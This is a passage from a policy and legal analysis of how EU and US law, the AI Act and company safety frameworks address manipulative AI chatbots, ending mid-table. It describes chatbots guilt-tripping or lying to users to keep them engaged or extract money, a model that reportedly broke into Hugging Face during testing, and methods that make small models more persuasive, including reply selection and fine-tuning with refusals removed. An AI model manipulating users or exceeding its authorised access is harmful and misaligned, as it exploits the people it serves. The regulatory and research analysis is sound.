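In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to change its terms. The terms required users to let the company combine their Facebook data with data from its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from outside websites and apps that used its tools. The Bundeskartellamt found that Facebook dominated the German market for social networks and that these terms exploited its users. It relied on Germany's own ban on abuse of dominance, and used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to judge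 the terms.

A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019, partly because it doubted that Facebook's dominance was the reason people had accepted the terms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reinstated the order in June 2020. It reasoned that many users wanted to share less data, and that one would expect a company in a competitive market to offer them that option. The Düsseldorf court then referred several questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023.

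The Court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. Such a breach can be an important clue, but it does not automatically prove an abuse. The authority must cooperate with the data protection regulators and may not contradict a decision they have taken on the same conduct.

The Court then considered whether Meta needed consent at all. A company may process data without consent if the processing is necessary to perform a contract, which the Court took to mean that the contract's main purpose could not be achieved otherwise. It doubted that personalised content met this test, since Meta could offer the network without it. Meta also could not rely on its commercial interest in personalised advertising, because users cannot reasonably expect a free network to use their data for that purpose without their consent. Consent was therefore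 the most plausible legal basis left for much of the disputed processing.

The Court held that dominance does not in itself prevent users from giving valid consent, but that it does bear on whether their consent is free. Users of a dominant network may be unable to refuse without losing something they need, and dominance can create a clear imbalance between the company and the user. Users must therefore be able to refuse data processing that the service does not require and still use the service. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court also considered it appropriate for users to be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook. The company must prove that consent was free.

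The judgment uses market power differently from the other laws discussed so far. The GDPR's consent rule binds companies of any size, but dominance makes it harder to satisfy. Lawmakers could design a manipulation rule the same way, banning manipulation by any company and applying closer scrutiny when users have no alternative. But the Court ruled on permission to use data, and did not consider whether a company may put emotional pressure on a user during a conversation.

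### How behavioural evidence entered EU cases

Authorities that want to prove manipulation have to show that people do not always choose in their own interest. Behavioural economics studies such departures from rational choice, for instance when people keep a default setting even though switching would be better for them. *Behavioural Economics in EU Competition Law* (Stones, 2025) traces how this idea entered Article 102 decisions, from the Microsoft cases of the 2000s to later cases against Google, Amazon and Apple.

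In its 2018 decision on Google's Android operating system, the Commission found that in 2016 people used Google for more than 95% of searches on Android devices, where it came pre-installed, but for less than 25% on Windows phones, where Microsoft's Bing came pre-installed. Part of this very large gap may exist because people who buy Windows phones like Microsoft's products more.

In the Google Shopping case, the Commission had a better way to separate the effect of a search result's position from the effect of its quality. The top result received about 35% of clicks, which might just mean that it was usually the best one. But moving the same result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half.

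Both decisions used evidence about groups of people. The Commission did not have to show that any particular user had made a mistake, so a case about chatbots could perhaps rest on similar statistics. But the Commission used the bias to explain why rivals could not win customers with a better product. It did not treat exploiting a bias as a separate wrong.

### The WhatsApp cases

The most prominent antitrust cases about chatbots concern Meta AI's place in WhatsApp. When AGCM announced its investigation on 30 July 2025 in *A576* (2025), it said that Meta might be "imposing" the chatbot on its users. It also warned that users could become locked in or functionally dependent on Meta AI, because its answers seemed to grow more useful as it gathered information about them. This was the closest either authority came to raising a concern about influence over users. But people who stay because the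 answers have improved are not necessarily being manipulated, and AGCM's main worry was that Meta would move its WhatsApp customers into the chatbot market without having to compete for them.

The dispute then turned to rivals' access. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, with full effect from 15 January 2026. AGCM extended its case to these terms in November. It argued that the harm to competition could be irreparable, partly because consumers are reluctant to change, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). On 24 December, AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission had opened its own case earlier that month for the rest of the European Economic Area.

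Meta let its rivals back in on 4 March 2026, but charged them a fee. In April, the European Commission took the preliminary view that the fee amounted to another ban, and extended its investigation to Italy (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). The Italian authority closed its own case as a result, Armellini (2026) reported on 8 June in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*.

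A day later, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's dominance and the abuse as findings "at first sight", because the main investigation is still open. The competition commissioner said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) that the order would last until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest.

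*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free. Meta's lawyers at Slaughter and May say that it appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026. The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that in it the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee restored meaningful access.

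The Commission's case is therefore about rivals' access to the business interface. In its announcements, the Commission does not accuse Meta AI of manipulating anyone or mention the pre-installed icon that first concerned AGCM. If it does not take up the icon, the closure of the Italian case will have ended the part of the dispute closest to influence over users.

The order requires Meta to admit competing assistants regardless of how they treat their users, and it does not restrict what Meta AI may say. More choice might still help users who dislike how one assistant treats them.

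### Why US law is narrower

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation. A plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals, rather than through a better product, greater skill or good luck. US law has no general equivalent of the EU's exploitative abuse. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful in itself, because the prospect of charging them encourages companies to innovate and take risks. By the same logic, a lawful monopolist that manipulates its customers into spending more would not normally violate Section 2.

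Deception can violate Section 2 when it protects a monopoly. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court considered Microsoft's tools for Java, a programming language that let developers write software for many operating systems. Java threatened Windows because people could switch more easily if their programs ran on other systems. Microsoft led developers to believe that software written with its tools would do so, but some of the tools' features worked properly only on Windows. The court found this deception anticompetitive because it protected the Windows monopoly by means other than a better product.

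The same court drew the opposite conclusion in *Rambus v. FTC* (2008). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found that Rambus, a memory technology company, hid its patent interests from an organisation that was setting industry standards. The court held that this was not monopolisation if the deception only let Rambus charge higher royalties, without shutting out a competing technology. A monopolist's chatbot that frightened users away from a rival product might therefore break the law, but one that frightened them into buying an upgrade probably would not. The FTC could still pursue the company in the second case under consumer protection law, which requires no proof of monopoly.

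Gregory Day and Abbey Stemler argue in *Are Dark Patterns Anticompetitive?* (2020) that antitrust law should take manipulation more seriously. Competition depends on customers being able to compare products and leave bad ones. Day and Stemler argue that dark patterns weaken that ability, so a platform can extract money, attention and data, and build market power, without offering a better product. Courts have tended to treat persuasion, including advertising, as a normal part of competition, and to worry about coercion. Day and Stemler place online manipulation closer to coercion because it interferes with people's freedom to make their own decisions.

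Day and Stemler's argument can also fit the approach of US courts, which focus on conduct that excludes competitors. A dark pattern that hides the cancel button keeps customers from switching to competitors. If enough customers stay for this reason, rivals may never grow large enough to compete effectively, particularly where a service improves as it gathers more data. But the plaintiff would still have to prove monopoly power and a substantial effect on competition. Many companies without monopoly power also hide the cancel button. Against them, the argument would at most support a claim that they were trying to become monopolists.

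### Speed, proof and free assistants

Antitrust cases often take longer than a chatbot stays on the market. The Bundeskartellamt opened its Facebook case in March 2016 and closed it in October 2024, after Meta had changed its practices and withdrawn its appeal. Setari and Siragusa describe a case about Microsoft Teams that began with complaints in 2020. The Commission opened formal proceedings in 2023 and set out its objections in June 2024, then accepted Microsoft's commitments without finding an infringement.

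Interim measures are the usual reply to this criticism, and in the WhatsApp case the Commission acted within eight months of Meta's announcement. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls the power strong but historically underused. Ribera has promised to use it again in similar circumstances, but the law allows interim measures only where there is a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. If a dominant company's chatbot exploits its users without weakening any rival, the Commission has no fast procedure under Article 102.

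Cases about chatbots are harder to prove than cases about search engines, because every user sees a different conversation and the company can change the model at any time. But authorities have strong powers to collect evidence. AGCM's officials, for example, inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary the day before they announced their case. A company that tests different replies on its users may already have the comparison an authority needs. If it has measured how much longer people stay after its chatbot guilt-trips them, it would struggle to claim it didn't know the effect.

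Another problem, according to Stones, is that the Commission examines biases case by case. This fits the evidence that biases depend on context, but it makes it hard for companies to predict which practices are illegal. Stones proposes that Article 102 decisions instead rely on "informed assumptions of irrationality", as the Digital Markets Act does. An authority could assume, for example, that most people keep the default option, without having to prove it each time. Stones accepts that this would sometimes condemn harmless conduct, but considers the gain in legal certainty worth it.

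The proposal works better for defaults than for conversations. Authorities have years of evidence on defaults from several cases, while research on manipulative chatbots is recent and its results vary. Appeals to guilt kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less belief change in the Google DeepMind studies. An assumption that emotional pressure works would hold for only some products.

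Manipulation can also make it harder to define the market. For free products, an authority can replace the usual price test by asking whether users would leave if quality fell slightly. But if a chatbot becomes more manipulative, its quality falls, yet people may use it more. An authority that judged quality by time spent would conclude that the product had improved. Even if it recognised the decline, it might conclude that users had no good alternatives, when they had several but the chatbot had pressured them into staying.

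The boundaries of the market are also uncertain. A companion app might compete only with other companion apps, or also with general assistants, games and social networks. Even a small company could dominate the narrower market, while perhaps no company would dominate the wider one. US law has some room for narrow markets. In the 1992 Kodak case, the Supreme Court accepted that customers who already owned one maker's equipment could form a market of their own. But many people can open a second chatbot in seconds for free, so dominance is hard to prove for any assistant without another source of market power.

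An authority can avoid much of this difficulty when a company uses its power in an established market to promote a chatbot, as AGCM and the Commission suspect Meta of doing with WhatsApp. The authority then needs to prove dominance only in the established market, where it has more experience and better data. If a company's only product is a chatbot, the authority must prove that the chatbot itself is dominant.

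## How do capability thresholds and risk tiers cover manipulation?

The EU's AI Act can apply to a chatbot whether or not its maker is dominant or has many users. It bans some manipulative AI systems outright, places systems meant to influence votes in a high-risk class, and gives extra duties to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Google and OpenAI also have safety frameworks that set out how they test new models for dangerous abilities and how they respond to any they find. Google's framework includes a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI's main framework had one until April 2025.

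### What an authority must prove under Article 5

Article 5(1) bans ten AI practices, two of which concern manipulation. Point (a) covers systems that manipulate or deceive anyone, and point (b) covers systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a markup of the July 2026 changes, shows that lawmakers left both points unchanged.

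To establish a breach of point (a), an authority has to prove that:

- someone put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it;
- the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
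- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a company runs a companion app and instructs its chatbot to plead with users who say goodbye. One user stays online an extra 20 minutes on a work night. Another believes the chatbot when it says the company will delete it unless he buys it virtual gifts, and he borrows €4,000 over four months to pay for them.

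| Element | The user who stays 20 minutes | The user who borrows €4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Banned technique | Probably: the company ordered the pleas | Yes: the threat of deletion is a lie |
| Impaired ability to decide | Doubtful: he can see what the chatbot is doing | Likely: he relies on false information |
| A decision he would not otherwise have taken | Likely | Likely |
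| Significant harm | No: he loses a little sleep | Probably: he is in debt |

The outcome will often depend on the harm requirement. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on health or financial interests, and recognises that harm can build up over time. If the first user lost an hour's sleep every night for a year and became ill, the ban might apply. It is less clear whether an authority could add up small losses across many people. The text mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", but EU courts have not yet decided whether a loss of two cents each for tens of millions of users would count.

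The ban also seems to require that the manipulation works. Harm only has to be likely, but the technique must change someone's decision. A user who ignores the chatbot's plea has suffered what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, which Article 5 does not cover by itself. The authority could still act against the app if the pleas worked on other users, which it might show with an experiment like De Freitas and colleagues'.

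Point (b) requires less proof. The authority must show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", that this materially distorts behaviour or is meant to, and that significant harm results or is likely. It does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the person's ability to decide was impaired. If the user who borrowed money were instead a 14-year-old who had spent a parent's savings, a violation of point (b) would be easier to prove. But loneliness is not on the list. The preamble's examples of a specific social or economic situation are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, so the authority would probably have to rely on point (a) for a lonely adult.

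Both bans depend on what the system does to people and how much it hurts them. A weak model from a two-person start-up can violate them as easily as a leading model from a dominant company. They also cover free, open-source systems, which are exempt from much of the Act. A company's size affects only the maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €700,000.

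### The criticism that the ban is too narrow

Boine argues that the ban is narrow because it rests on mistaken assumptions about human rationality. One difficulty is the word "purposefully". A developer that rewards a model for long conversations may never ask it to guilt-trip users, but the model may learn to do so because it keeps them talking.

In the doctoral thesis *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) extends the criticism to EU privacy and consumer law. Boine uses AI companions to show the harm such gaps allow, from emotional distress to severe psychological manipulation.

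Boine suggests interpreting the Act's key terms more broadly and defining manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves." This would probably cover the user who stayed online for 20 minutes, because the chatbot used his affection to defeat his decision to go to bed. It would probably not cover a chatbot that frightened a smoker into quitting at the smoker's request. But without a requirement of significant harm, the definition could also cover many ordinary sales tricks, and courts would have to work out what each person really wanted.

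The European Commission interpreted the ban fairly broadly in guidelines it published in February 2025. It wrote that a system can use manipulative techniques even if no human intended it to, for example because it learned them from its training data or from human feedback. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. This answers much of the objection about purpose, although the guidelines do not bind the courts. The objection about harm remains, because the Commission cannot use guidelines to remove a requirement in the statute.

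### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. It added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for both bans.

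Neither new ban concerns manipulation, but a rule on manipulation could be worded similarly. A company may not market a system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design and the company has not taken adequate steps to prevent them. The authority does not have to show that the company wanted the images or that they caused significant harm. Under a similar rule for manipulation, a company would break the law if its companion app regularly guilt-tripped users and it had done little to stop this. Such a rule would be harder to apply, because an inspector can usually recognise a sexual image by looking at it, but whether "please don't go" is manipulative depends on the rest of the conversation.

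The manipulation bans have applied since February 2025. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), written before August 2026, reported no formal enforcement action over prohibited practices. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes investigations by the Commission and British and Irish regulators, but they concern sexualised images made with AI tools such as Grok, the chatbot on X. Without a decided case on manipulation, companies and regulators can only guess how much evidence each element of the bans requires. The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

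### Systems meant to influence votes

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI that lawmakers consider high-risk. One entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. A company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and register it in an EU database.

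These duties do not apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so they will not be in force for the French presidential election in spring 2027.

Whether a system belongs to the class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot that a political party builds to win over undecided voters is high-risk. A general assistant is not high-risk if its maker does not offer it for that purpose, even if thousands of people ask it whom to vote for and follow its advice. If a campaign uses a general assistant to win over voters, the campaign becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties.

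The class therefore depends on what is at stake, regardless of the method. The same duties apply to the party's chatbot whether it gives voters accurate facts or tries to scare them. This is too broad for a rule against manipulation, although there may be other good reasons to supervise automated campaigning.

It also covers too little, because Annex III has no similar entry for systems that influence what people buy or how long they stay online. A companion app could still count as high-risk if it inferred users' emotions from their voices or faces, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. But the Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, which excludes an app that judges a user's mood from typed messages. Most such apps will have only the duties in Article 50, which include telling people they are talking to a machine.

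### Models above 10^25 FLOP

The Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It presumes this when the developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

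training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. These totals would be the same whether the developer trained the model to be honest or to keep lonely people talking.

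A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. As under the Digital Markets Act, the developer can try to rebut the presumption, here by arguing that its model is an exception and lacks high-impact capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Most describe the model itself: its parameters, training data and training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on tests of ability. The criteria also include the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, the same number that the Digital Markets Act uses for business users. The number of registered end users is also a criterion, but the annex gives no figure for it.

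Reach can therefore count towards designation in a regime based mainly on capability, much as lock-in can under the Digital Markets Act. But reach alone might not be enough, because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Commission could therefore struggle to designate a popular but mediocre model.

The model's developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report incidents. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model does not take on these duties, even if it fine-tunes the model to hold users' attention. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than it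 takes to train a model to plead with users.

### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how developers should assess systemic risks, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta declined.

The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories are expected to set measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and to decide in advance which levels of risk they will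 accept.

A disinformation campaign before an election clearly fits this description. An AI companion that exploits its users one by one fits less well, although a very popular one could distort the behaviour of a large population. In both cases, the Code concerns what the model makes possible, and the model's developer may have no say in how another company's app uses it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

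Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The version in force, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 2026. A model reaches the "critical capability level" for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, to the point where it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

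Google DeepMind runs experiments with people, including the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, to find out how close a model is to a capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes three phases. Researchers first record what participants think about a topic. They then randomly assign participants to a model instructed to manipulate, a model without those instructions, or a comparison group that uses no AI. Afterwards, they measure participants' opinions again, test whether participants will act on them, and explain the experiment.

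These experiments measure both efficacy (how much the model changes people's minds) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics), but the critical level depends on efficacy. Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning the risk that "threat actors" use a model to cause harm. If such a person orders a model to manipulate, the model's own propensity matters less. But a model that often manipulated people without being told to, and with modest success, would not reach the level. Google's framework does consider a model's propensities when assessing the risk that it acts against its developers' wishes.

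Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches it, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google may only move the alert threshold.

At the critical level, Google must develop and test safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or checking who its users are. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to accept it before Google releases the model outside the company. Google also recommends extra security against theft of the model, but considers anything stricter unjustified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

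Market conditions affect Google's decision to release a model. Google considers the scale of the deployment, since a small private release may carry much less risk than a large public one. It also considers what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but two companies could each use the other's weak safeguards to justify their own.

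The 2026 version of Google's framework added a lower tier for models that could cause significant rather than severe harm. This tier covers weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation. A chatbot that makes each user lose some sleep or a few euros is therefore well below every threshold in the framework, though Google says it has other safety practices for less severe risks.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the new version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This is a particular problem for manipulation, because terms such as "substantially" and "severe scale" leave Google much room to decide whether a model has reached the capability threshold.

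### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, went further than Google's does now. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. It said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion because its written arguments narrowly passed the threshold for that rating.

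The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, which are now biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

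The new version also set stricter conditions for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The last condition is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because influence tends to build slowly and people can change their minds back. Google similarly observed that the harm is slow, but used this to justify lighter security and kept the threshold.

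OpenAI (2026) gave a fuller explanation a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which describes how the company complies with the Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation because the Code does, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI argues that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations", such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand. The document sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which expects measurable tiers.

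The Google DeepMind experiments give some support to the argument for monitoring. The same model used manipulative cues far more often when instructed to, so a test before release can miss what a deployer later tells the model to do. But monitoring detects manipulation only after people have been exposed to it. OpenAI also knows more about its own products than about another company's companion app that runs on its model. When it releases a model for anyone to download, as it did with gpt-oss in August 2025, it cannot monitor most of the use.

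Ordinary consumer manipulation would be unlikely to count under the governance framework even if OpenAI set tiers for it. The framework deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The invented assistant in the first section caused at most €12 million of harm over six months.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. It did so because its Astra model may have reached the critical level for cyberattacks and because another model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Neither reason concerns persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three tracked categories as in 2025.

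## Do more capable models manipulate more?

The AI Act's compute threshold and Google's critical capability level both single out the most capable models. In experiments with people, more capable models have been somewhat more persuasive. How often a model manipulates depends more on its training and instructions than on its capability, and some of the most capable models refuse manipulative tasks that weaker ones carry out.

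### The case for a capability trigger

The argument for attaching duties to capable models has three premises:

1. A model's ability to influence people limits how much harm each manipulation attempt can do.
2. Developers can measure this ability before release, while they can still add safeguards or withhold the model.
3. Duties attached to the model protect people from everyone who might misuse it, including people no regulator has heard of.

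Misuse is the hardest objection for supporters of size-based triggers to answer. A fraudster who rents access to a leading model has no market share and no loyal users, but can hold thousands of conversations at once. Neither antitrust law nor the Digital Markets Act applies to the fraudster, whereas safeguards in the model might stop the fraud.

The argument also assumes that models above the threshold are much more capable than those below it and a deployer cannot cheaply make a weak model as persuasive as a strong one.

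These claims are easier to test if we separate three quantities. Ability is how much an attempt by a model changes people's minds or actions. Tendency is how often the model uses manipulative methods without being told to. Success outside the laboratory is how much it changes what people think and do in ordinary life, where they can end the conversation at any time. In the first section's formula for expected harm, ability corresponds to the effect per attempt and tendency to the chance of an attempt. Most experiments measure only ability, and they usually count honest persuasion along with manipulation.

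### How much does size add?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They collected 720 short messages on ten US policy issues from 24 models, and ran an experiment with 25,982 American adults. Some participants read a message by a model, some read one by a human and some read nothing. A message from a model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters, raised agreement with the policy by 5.77 percentage points compared with reading nothing. The researchers' estimates imply this relationship:

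change in agreement ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in size adds the same 2.9 points, so going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters adds no more than going from 7 billion to 70 billion. Size was also a weak predictor of how persuasive an individual model was. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters.

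The larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they were more reliable at the basic task of writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. When the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The best models already had perfect scores on the basic task, so the researchers expected that making models larger would add little persuasiveness. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered only single written messages.

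A chatbot can also answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written.

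The experiments compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.50 |
| Selecting each reply of an open Llama model with a second model trained to predict persuasion | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
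| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

Models trained with more compute were more persuasive, but other changes had a larger effect. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though the two are probably the same size and differ in their post-training. The study estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to gain 3.5 points from scale alone (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). The newer GPT-4o was also 2.7 points more persuasive than Grok 3, which took roughly 12 times as much compute to train.

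Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of scale among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This group included the largest commercial models, which a compute threshold is meant to cover.

The small gain from personal information is surprising, since many warnings about AI persuasion concern messages tailored to the individual. But the experiments dealt with political opinions, and knowing that someone is lonely might be more useful to a company that wants to keep them talking.

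The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of opinion change. The claims were often wrong, particularly when the researchers pushed models to make more of them. When they told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

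A persuasiveness test can give the same score to a model that persuades people with accurate facts and to one that overwhelms them with false claims. Only the second fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which includes misrepresenting information. This complicates the premise that a model's ability limits the harm it can do.

### How a small model caught up with GPT-4o

The same experiments showed that a deployer can make up for a weak model with few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade people. They used these to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn of a new conversation, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

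Selecting the replies raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, while GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25, or 51 times as much. At the study's rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, that difference would add 2.7 points. Selecting the replies added about as much without further training Llama.

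The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two models, so the Act would treat the two products differently even though they were equally persuasive in the experiment. To cover Llama-3.1-8B, the EU would have to lower the threshold more than thirteenfold, and the new threshold would also cover many models that nobody uses to persuade. A threshold for modifications would not help either, because the deployer can select replies without modifying the model. Selecting replies would also work for other goals. For example, a companion app could train its reward model to predict which reply will keep the user online longest.

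But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service. The small model therefore relied on a large one, and the study did not test whether a small reward model would work as well. A rule that counted all the models in a product would have covered this system, and OpenAI could in principle have refused to train the reward model.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) instead directly changed a small model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with most refusals already removed. They trained it first on conspiracy texts, until it stopped refusing to write persuasively, and then on persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the final training made the model's texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, a small effect. Texts by GPT-4, a much larger model, changed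 opinions no more than a neutral text did.

This is weaker evidence, since the sample was small and participants only read texts. Training on examples of successful persuasion helped in Dalmiere and colleagues' study but made no significant difference in the 2025 experiments. Even so, both teams made an 8-billion-parameter model more persuasive at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

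### Frontier models against expert humans

The strongest evidence that ability matters comes from newer models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments again measured the change in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the fourth measured donations.

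| Human persuaders | AI's advantage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points of agreement |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points of agreement |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 points of agreement |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points of agreement |
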